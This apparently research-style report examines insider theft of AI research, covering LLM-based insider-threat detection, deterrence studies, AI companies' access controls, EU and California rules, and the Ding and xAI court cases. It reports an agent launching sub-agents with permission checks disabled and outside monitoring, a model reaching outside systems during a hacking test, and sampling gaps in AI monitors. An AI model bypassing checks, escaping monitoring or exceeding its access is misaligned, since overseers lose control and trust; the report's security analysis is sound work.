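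All ten models caught the two insiders whose behaviour left several kinds of evidence, but they did much worse with a victim. One of the insiders telephoned a colleague, Chris, and then got into his account. Every model connected the call with the strange sign-in, yet eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. A company that acted on those eight verdicts would have investigated the victim. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him, because he had been working normally on his usual devices while someone else was using his account from a new one.

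One insider's assigned behaviours included excessive repository cloning, but none of the models received credit for identifying it. Flynt's scoring required the exact name of the behaviour, so this result may understate what the models noticed. In other ways, the test was easier than real monitoring, because the records included fields that real logs rarely have, such as ones that marked a network address as anomalous or linked the last stage of a file theft to its first day. Newer models may do better, but showing that would require a much larger test.

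Another method uses a language model to learn the baseline. The model trains on written summaries of ordinary working days, and the worse it predicts a new day's summary, the higher that day scores. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that the score depended on both the worker's behaviour and personal details in the summary, such as the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality. In comparisons between a day of misconduct and a normal day by the same insider, the misconduct scored higher 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When Angdembay scored only the behaviour, this rose to 85 per cent.

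He also tested a common method for explaining why such a model flagged someone. The method identifies patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misconduct. Removing these patterns made the model's predictions worse, but no more so on those days than on comparable normal days. An analyst given such an explanation might therefore think the model had detected theft when it had not.

Angdembay's work and Audit-LLM both used CERT, a widely used set of simulated logs. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that ordinary behaviour in CERT is too predictable, so software tested on it will probably raise more false alarms in a real company. For now, a sensible use of a language model is to gather the evidence for and against an alert, with links to the original log entries, for a person to judge. That person should know that an insider can write commit messages and tickets to mislead the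 model.

### Being caught and being punished

Detection can also discourage people from trying. In the simplest economic account, someone steals if the gain *G* is greater than the probability of being caught, *p*, multiplied by the loss on being caught, *L*:

*G* > *p* × *L*.

In theory, doubling the certainty of punishment (*p*) deters as much as doubling its severity (*L*). Since monitoring costs more than threatening punishment, the economist Gary Becker's work on crime implies that an efficient policy would combine little monitoring with heavy punishment. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) note in *Cleaning House* that firms rarely do this.

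An AI company has practical reasons to work on certainty, because it can raise *p* quickly and by itself. It can also dismiss an employee and sue, but a court decides any further penalty, perhaps years later. Monitoring deters staff only if they know about it, but insiders who knew the exact rules could stay below the limits. Google's compromise is to explain Facade's method to its staff while keeping the trained model and its data confidential.

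### Warning emails in a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested the effect of telling employees that their improper access had been noticed. In the first seven months of 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre detected 444 employees opening patient records without permission or a work reason. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access, pointing out what they had done and calling it a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning.

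During the period, four of the warned employees (2 per cent) repeated the improper access, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40 per cent). The risk of a repeat was about 95 per cent lower among those warned. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the difference came from the message. The warned employees may well have feared punishment, and some may have learned from the message that they were breaking a rule.

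Several features of the trial limit what it says about theft:

- It measured repeat offences. All 444 employees had already opened a record improperly, and the trial didn't test whether monitoring stops a first attempt.
- The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, and 313 of them involved the same patient as before. These look like people returning to the record of someone they knew. Only 13 violations involved a different patient, compared with none in the warned group, so there is little evidence about people who move from one target to another.
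- It took place at one institution, and the software could count only the access it detected.
- Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized, but also write that the centre chose the recipients at random. Their description of the statistical test mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another study. One of the three worked at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

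The gap between 2 and 40 per cent is too large for the mistake about the test to explain. If warned employees told their colleagues about the emails, the true effect may have been larger. The trial is good evidence that a quick, specific message stops casual snooping from becoming a habit. An AI company could send almost the same email to an engineer who opens another team's results out of curiosity.

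### Theft in restaurants

The restaurant study is a closer match for theft for gain. Pierce and colleagues followed 392 restaurants in five American chains as each installed software that sent managers a weekly report of suspected theft by waiters. In the most common trick, a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves the drink to another customer's bill in the computer and keeps the money. The supplier installed the software in an order that suited its own staff, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with others still waiting. The supplier also ran the software on older sales records, which revealed thefts that managers had never seen.

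Identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 per cent. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, though the mix of restaurants changed over that time. It came mainly from the same people stealing less rather than from honest replacements for those who left, and the published version of *Cleaning House* repeats this conclusion.

The study helps to separate the effect of more certain detection from that of harsher punishment, because punishment seems to have changed little. A few managers dismissed the waiters whom the software identified, but most were reluctant to, since they would have had to replace so many and new staff are expensive to train. Most instead told staff about the software or let word of it spread. Pierce and colleagues also cite a field experiment in call centres, in which a higher chance of an audit led some workers to invent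 fewer donations.

The 22 per cent fall is much smaller than the hospital's 95 per cent, but the two are not comparable because the hospital wrote to individuals about a particular act, while waiters heard that a system existed. The restaurant software also reported only the most blatant cases, because its makers wanted to avoid false accusations. Waiters who worked out what it could detect may have switched to other methods, which would have appeared in the study as less theft. Sales rose by about 7 per cent, which might mean that hidden theft also fell, or that waiters worked harder for tips to make up for the lost income.

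### Planned theft and state-backed insiders

Waiters and hospital staff mostly wanted to keep their jobs, and they did harm through small, repeated acts. Someone who plans to take a training codebase to a new employer may need to act only once. A warning email the next morning would arrive too late to stop the copying, and the threat of dismissal would not deter someone who is about to resign. In the restaurants, waiters with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave once monitoring began. Their departure ended the restaurants' losses, whereas a lab's losses would only start after an engineer left with a copy of the code.

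Some deterrence remains, because a stolen method is worth little to an engineer who can't safely use it. Lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of the new job still count towards *L*. The company can raise *p* by telling every employee, well before they think of leaving, that it reviews several months of copying whenever someone resigns. When someone gives notice, it can repeat this and ask them to explain particular clones. I expect this to work best on people who tell themselves they are only keeping their own work, but neither study tested it.

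A state-backed insider differs even more from the people in these studies. A state-trained agent will expect the logs and can read a little at a time within an assigned job, where Facade can't detect misuse. Punishment is also less likely to deter someone who can leave the country or whose relatives are under threat.

Monitoring may still influence the state behind an agent. If placing the agent took years, a real risk of discovery gives the handlers a reason to ask for less, or to ask more slowly. The hospital result may be relevant to employees whom a recruiter is still drawing in through small favours. If the security team follows up on the first odd request with a friendly question the same day, the employee can report the approach before there is anything serious to hide. This is a hope based on a trial about snooping by hospital staff, and no published experiment has tested it on spies.

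## What AI companies say they do, and what the rules require

AI companies disclose more about who can access their model weights than about who can read their research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described multi-party approval and permissions that expire, but in their main security disclosures they don't explain how they divide research among teams or whether an outsider could tell if they had altered an access log. Companies also tend to describe current controls, plans and recommendations to the rest of the industry in the same documents, so readers can easily credit them with controls they have only proposed.

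### OpenAI

OpenAI's fullest account of its internal permissions is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). Researchers requested access through AccessManager, a service that OpenAI had built. When a researcher searched for a resource, GPT-4 suggested roles that would give access to it, and each role's policy determined who had to approve the request. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless renewed.

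The suggestions addressed a common cause of excessive access. An engineer who doesn't know that a narrow role exists will ask for a broad one, because it is sure to work. OpenAI relied on the requester, and then on approvers where the policy required them, to catch bad suggestions. The requester has little reason to object to a role that grants too much access, so the approvers are the more important check.

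OpenAI listed algorithmic secrets alongside weights among the assets it had to protect. It described requiring approval from more than one person for access to weights and for changes to its infrastructure code, but the rule on code changes doesn't limit who can read the code. OpenAI also allowed exceptions when research needed them, with other controls to compensate, but didn't say how often this happened. It deliberately withheld its detection methods. A security consultancy had tested the research environment by simulating attacks, but OpenAI didn't publish the firm's name or findings.

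Later statements are less specific. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was tightening permissions and network access across its research systems after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI made these changes because of how models behaved, and a company can restrict what its models can access without restricting what its staff can read. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that builds access systems for weights, customer data and critical systems. The advertisement is evidence that OpenAI is still investing in such controls, but it does not show how strict they are.

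### Anthropic

In July 2023, Anthropic recommended that AI companies adopt multi-party approval for the systems they use to develop frontier models, and grant access only for a business reason and a limited time.

By October 2024 Anthropic had a broader plan. In notes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to manage severe risks, Anthropic (2023) described several levels of clearance, separate permissions for each role, and compartments based on the type of asset. The assets to be protected included training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run). The plan also included central storage of security logs, monitoring of access to weights and other valuable intellectual property, and fake model weights as decoys. Few public statements by AI companies apply the need-to-know principle to research this clearly. But Anthropic called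 the descriptions non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place, without saying which.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes controls that the company says it uses. It lists ten for model weights, including these:

- A second employee must approve any request for access to weights "and other sensitive resources".
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems that contain weights.
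- Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour.
- Security logs go to a central system, where software looks for anomalies.

Anthropic doesn't say what the other sensitive resources are, or whether anyone could alter the central logs unnoticed. The list concerns weights and doesn't include the compartments for training techniques, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic built them.

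Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models has excluded "sophisticated insiders", which the Risk Report defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to access, not skill. The standard covers a member of the sales team who tries to steal the weights, but not an engineer who works with them every day. The second approver and the logs still apply to that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would stop a theft, and says that defending against such people would take more investment than it has made so far.

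Anthropic's policy recommends more than that for the industry as a whole. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version urges protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and recommends RAND's fourth security level for model weights.

Anthropic's most ambitious plan for logs is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with deadlines. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI analyse them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Because the goal covers development activity in general, it could include people who read training code or experiment results but never access the weights. When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, it revised several other goals but left this one and its deadline unchanged, and it reported no progress on it.

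The same update describes work on isolated networks, which RAND's experts associate with the strictest protection. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolation would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity researchers would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put other work ahead of the matching physical security. It had also begun to sign all its internal token traffic, the text its models take in and produce, so that it can detect changes. Anthropic has so far found one harmless fault this way. The signatures make the models' output tamper-evident, but they don't cover the record of who opened a repository.

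### The failures Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the February assessment and described several failures of access control and monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described one of these failures as the most serious item in the document. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who supply human feedback. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The gap affected what contractors could obtain from a model but gave nobody access to Anthropic's code or weights.

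rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, explains that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have caught, so reviewers had no warnings to look at for eleven months. The blog says Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, but doesn't say what finally drew attention to it. Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A company that lets one setting disable both a control and its log can mistake a failure of the control for a lack of incidents.

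Another incident is closer to research theft. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and monitoring didn't cover those either. Staff found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. Staff might never have noticed an agent that copied a training recipe and deleted nothing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

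In a third case, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but they had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic noticed.

Even traffic that Anthropic does monitor may go unexamined, because the company checks only a sample of some kinds. Its AI monitors review every output from some common agent tools, but only 0.2 per cent of one broad category of internal traffic and 0.02 per cent of what remains. If the sampling is random, an agent that makes 100 requests in the 0.2 per cent category has a chance of

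1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18 per cent

that a monitor sees even one of them. Software narrows the results to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read, compared with about 20 transcripts a week in February. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It is still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

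### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies have published safety frameworks that say less about access. Most of their measures apply only once a model reaches a certain level of danger.

| Framework | What it says about access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels for weights, with the fourth level for a model that could automate AI research | Recommendation for the whole field |
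| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Restricts a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk one to a small number of experts | Commitment that depends on the model's risk rating |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Restricts the weights of the most capable models to core research, safety and security teams, and calls for well-maintained access lists | Commitment that depends on the model's risk rating |
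| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Says that xAI's security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | Claim about current practice, with little detail |

Meta's rule is a form of need to know, but it limits who may use a model and doesn't cover the methods behind it. Google DeepMind was more concrete in the May 2024 first version of its framework. One of its levels prevented anyone outside the core research team from reaching raw weights on their own authority, with exceptions for business need. Later versions refer to RAND's levels instead, which makes companies easier to compare but reveals less about Google's own systems.

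Google has revealed far more in its engineering papers on Zanzibar and Facade, so a company can evidently publish the design of such controls without making them useless.

xAI's phrase "critical model information" could cover code and training methods as well as weights, which makes its claim unusually broad. The claim is also hard to assess. A government employee accidentally exposed access to xAI's internal models only a month before the framework came out. That doesn't show that a determined thief would have succeeded, but a thief could have used the same access.

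### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text, which explains the law but doesn't create duties, mentions securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders.

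The Code then lists measures, which a company may replace with others that achieve the same objectives:

- **Access.** The company authorises only the people and software that need to reach unreleased weights, requires more than a password to sign in, and audits these permissions at least every six months.
- **Copies.** It keeps a register of every device and location where it stores weights, and raises an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
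- **Insiders.** It checks the backgrounds of people who have access to weights or could reasonably obtain it, and trains staff to recognise and report insider threats. The Code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat too.
- **Detection.** It runs software that looks for suspicious activity on its devices and networks, and has a security team to respond.

None of these measures specifies a tamper-evident access log. The Code's detailed access rules protect only unreleased weights, so an engineer who can read all the training code but cannot access the weights could join without the background check. Monitoring company devices may catch that engineer copying code, which gives research some incidental protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these measures. Meta declined to sign.

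California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers choose their own controls but must follow the framework they publish. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

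SB 53 doesn't require a developer to describe how it protects code or algorithmic insights. Its incident-reporting rule requires a company to report unauthorised access to weights only if the access results in death or injury. If a departing engineer took a complete training recipe, the company wouldn't have to report it under that rule.

The focus on weights makes sense for laws about catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist group would struggle to use a stolen recipe. It makes much less sense against a rival company or a state that already has the computers to use it. To them the recipe may be worth more than the weights, and they are also the thieves most likely to recruit an insider.

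### Whether outsiders can check

A dispute about Anthropic shows how little outsiders can establish from published commitments. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably breaking its promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic serves its models from data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, staff could open a machine that held the weights and change the data centre's access logs to hide the visit. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

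Habryka, who had no inside information, used the cloud regions that offered Claude to infer where the weights were. He judged from Anthropic's technical recommendations that ordinary data centres lacked the necessary protection. He didn't call Anthropic reckless, and he estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant even a provider's executives could not get the weights. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Another participant, Holden, who wrote of "our RSP", agreed that the threat was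 out of scope. He counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders, and doubted that executives would approve stealing from a partner.

Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the commitment, while he and others had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Holden didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, but said he would press for clearer wording.

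Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, and few readers would guess that an Amazon executive was an Anthropic insider. His conclusion about security is weaker, because it depends on what the data centres actually do, which Anthropic wouldn't describe and he couldn't inspect. The February 2026 Risk Report still includes corporate espionage among the threats that Anthropic protects against and still defines sophisticated insiders by their access, but it doesn't say whether a cloud provider's staff can be insiders. This dispute was about weights, and Habryka could at least see which regions offered the model. He would have no similar public information to help him work out who can read a training repository.

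Outside reviewers with private access can learn more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with other materials. The report came with an appendix on weight security. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Reviewing a document can reveal gaps in its argument, but showing that a permission works requires a test. According to rud.is, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

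*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that METR's researchers would get employee-level access for safety reviews. An evaluator with this access could compare a company's claims with what its systems allow. The arrangement also adds insiders, so the evaluators' accounts need the same limits and logs as everyone else's. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them and how to protect their independence.

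thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in who sits on its board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. He still found the report moderately reassuring, because Anthropic had volunteered alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. I think that is reasonable, since a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to have described eleven months without filters. But Anthropic may have left out other failures or, as with the unlogged agents, have no record of them.

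SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU Code, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office fuller documents than the public sees. A regulator can therefore challenge some claims that outsiders can't, although vague claims are still hard to challenge.

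Companies could also make narrower claims that are easier to verify, for example that an outside witness signs the tree heads of their access logs. None of these six companies' disclosures mentions such a witness.

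## What cases of insider copying at AI companies show

Court cases reveal details of access controls that companies seldom publish, because prosecutors and plaintiffs have to explain who could open which files, and the defence has reason to dispute their account. The most detailed case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about AI supercomputers. xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and OpenAI, the company he was leaving to join. Most of what is known about those two disputes comes from xAI's allegations.

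### Linwei Ding's access and copying

Ding joined Google in May 2019. His duties included writing software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs) run AI work efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to see confidential information about the hardware in Google's data centres, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it. The indictment says Google gave access to the material he took only to employees whose duties related to it. But his lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026).

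Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding copied internal documents to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, while still working for Google.

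Google logged file transfers and used software to watch for some kinds of data leaving its network. Ding changed the form of the documents before uploading them. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported that a Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying the documents as Google's and so evaded the company's internal security systems. Google also had software, Facade, that looks for people reading documents outside their usual work, but it would probably not have flagged Ding for reading documents close to his own job.

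### How Google found out

Google discovered the copying in December 2023. The indictment gives this sequence:

- **2 December.** While in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it.
- **8 December.** He told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier uploads.
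- **14 December.** He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- **26 December.** He resigned.
- **29 December.** Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads.

The monitoring software detected one upload within six days. But Google did not find the main theft until 19 months after it began, when news from outside the company prompted a search of records Google already had. Searching those records on 8 December, when the investigator accepted Ding's statement, would have revealed the same uploads.

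The delay gave him time to make another copy. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites the Department of Justice as saying that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. That was after he had signed the statement. An investigator who finds one improper transfer should therefore search the person's full history before interviewing them, and suspend their access if the search finds others.

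The case also shows the value of keeping records for a long time. Ding's last upload in the main series was on 2 May 2023, nearly eight months before Google searched. If Google had kept its transfer records for only 180 days, as GitHub does with most audit events, it would have found no record of those uploads.

Google's software compared the places where employees scanned their badges with the places from which they signed in. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at his request, so Google's records falsely indicated that he was at the office. Google discovered this only when investigators watched camera footage of the entrance. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the deception, because the badge system had correctly recorded three scans of Ding's badge.

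### The verdict and later rulings

The jury deliberated for three hours before convicting Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Jurors told Miller (2026, *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*) that they based their decision on the kind of information he took and how he took it, so the method that got the documents past Google's monitoring helped to convict him.

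In June, Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or new trial on the trade-secret counts and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August, Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

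The dates of the copying were crucial to the August decision. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding promoted his links with Chinese state bodies in November 2023, but the uploads had ended that spring. Courthouse News reported that, at an earlier hearing, Judge Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring from his actions in November. The judge also doubted that moving the documents to a laptop in December was a new theft, because Ding had already stolen them. Accurate records of when someone copied material can therefore help a defendant as well as the company.

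On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also had to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. NDTV Profit gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient.

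The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

As a deterrent, the sentence is modest, and it came two years and eight months after Google discovered the theft. The restitution equals roughly 13 months of the salary the Chinese start-up had offered him. Losing his career is probably a harsher penalty than either, though that may not deter an engineer who expects to work abroad. In October 2026, the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that had invested in it and on three related companies. The sanctions may deter investors from backing someone who offers a former employer's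 secrets, even if the thief is beyond the reach of US law.

### xAI's suits over departing engineers

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025 for breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes him as one of the company's first engineers. According to xAI, he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, and later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. That is xAI's account of the admission, and no trial court has ruled on it.

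At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reports that he was also under criminal investigation. Law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary, *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, says the order reflects a finding that xAI was likely to succeed against him. Judges make such findings early, on limited evidence, so the order does not establish that Li stole anything.

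xAI accuses him of taking its "entire code base". If this is true, one account could reach all the code. This can easily happen at a start-up that gives its first engineers access to everything and never withdraws it.

xAI knew enough to confront Li before he admitted anything. An alert, a review of his activity when he resigned or a tip could each have led to that. Engadget's *xAI sues an ex-employee for allegedly stealing trade secrets about Grok* reports that he allegedly disguised files and deleted traces of what he had done. Deleting traces on a laptop would not have removed any log entries already stored elsewhere.

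xAI's case against OpenAI has gone worse. It claimed that OpenAI had knowingly benefited from its secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who moved there at about the same time. xAI tried again in March, and she dismissed that version too. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she regarded the questions that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects as a routine part of hiring.

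The rulings show that a company's own logs can prove little about a competitor. xAI's records might show a file leaving its network, but xAI would need evidence from Li or from inside OpenAI to prove that OpenAI obtained or used the file. The rulings don't decide whether Li took anything.

In a related case, Musk's social media company X Corp. sued Yao Yue, its former head of infrastructure optimization, in December 2025 after firing her. It alleges that she copied 6 million lines of source code to USB drives and used the code to start her own business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025). At 40 characters a line, that much code would take up 240 megabytes, which would fit on almost any USB drive.

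### What each control could have done

The table assumes that the allegations against Li and Yue are true, which no trial has established.

| Case | Would narrower compartments have reduced the loss? | Would repository permissions have blocked it? | Did logs detect it or prove it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing) | Probably. Much of the material concerned chips that Google designs itself, while his listed duties concerned GPU software | Partly. Equivalent limits on documents could have blocked the chip designs, but not what his job required | They detected one late upload and proved the main theft afterwards |
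| Li, xAI (alleged) | Yes, unless his work required the whole codebase | Partly. They could have blocked code outside his current tasks | Unclear. xAI noticed something before he admitted it |
| Engineers who joined OpenAI (suit dismissed twice) | Each could have taken less knowledge with them | Not for anything they remembered | Logs could not show what OpenAI received |
| Yue, X Corp. (alleged) | Probably little, since the code seems close to her own job | Probably not, but a ban on USB drives could have | X Corp. can state how many lines she took, so it probably has some record |

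Narrower access would probably have helped most in the Ding case. The trade secrets included detailed specifications of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs itself. As a GPU software engineer, Ding may have needed to know how TPUs behave when both types of chip share a data centre, but a summary without the TPU's internal design would probably have been enough. Google's lawyers or engineers might dispute this, because according to the indictment his job justified access to hardware information. Even without access to the detailed TPU specifications, he could still have taken the GPU material.

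Ding had authorized access, and the engineers in the other three cases allegedly used access they already held or remembered what they had learned. None of the four cases depended on bypassing a permission check, so a stronger sign-in system would address a different threat.

### Tracing a leak from the logs

When an employee leaks a document to a journalist, the company knows what got out but not who was responsible. It can search the access logs for everyone who opened the document, which may be far fewer people than had permission to open it. A second leak narrows the list further. Suppose that 300 of a company's 5,000 employees opened each of two leaked documents. If the two groups were independent, about

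300 × 300 / 5,000 = 18

people would have opened both by chance. With a third document of the same kind, only one person would remain on average, apart from the leaker.

Real groups overlap much more, because teammates tend to read the same documents. If all three documents concerned one project, most of its members might have opened them all, and the search would do little to identify the leaker. The leaker may also be missing from the list because they heard the contents in a meeting or read them on a colleague's screen. A short list from the logs is a reason to look for other evidence before firing anyone, even if only one person opened all three documents.

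A compartment makes this search easier because fewer people could have opened the document. If 160,000 people can open it and the company has not logged who did, investigators have very little evidence to start from.

### Controls as evidence in court

US federal law protects information as a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. An access control that fails to stop a theft can therefore still help to show that the stolen information was a trade secret.

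The indictment against Ding lists Google's security measures, including guards, cameras, badges, access restrictions based on job duties, logs of file transfers, security training and signed agreements. Some of these would not have stopped an engineer from copying documents he was allowed to read, but they helped prosecutors argue that Google treated the material as confidential and that Ding knew it.

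His lawyers attacked the same measures in closing, arguing that many documents were open to more than 160,000 people, that some had no confidentiality notice and that some of the information was already public in patents. They also said staff didn't understand Google's labels. "No one seemed to know what the system was," one lawyer told the jury, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

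The jury still convicted Ding on all seven trade-secret counts. Wide internal access evidently doesn't prevent a conviction, at least when a company has other protections. But jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, and each count covered a whole category, so the convictions don't mean that jurors found Google's handling of every document adequate. The convictions also don't establish whether the figure of 160,000 was right.

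The legal standard is much lower than the one a security team needs. A company could meet it while letting so many people read the material that one of them is almost certain to leak it.

The records that help in court are mostly ones that a well-run compartment produces anyway:

- The authorization list shows that the company limited access, and how narrowly.
- A signed agreement that names the compartment shows that the employee knew what was secret.
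- A request with a stated reason shows what the employee had permission to do, which makes it easier to prove that copying for another purpose was improper.
- The access log shows what the employee took and when. If an outside witness has signed its tree heads, the defence will find it harder to argue that the company changed the log after the dispute began.

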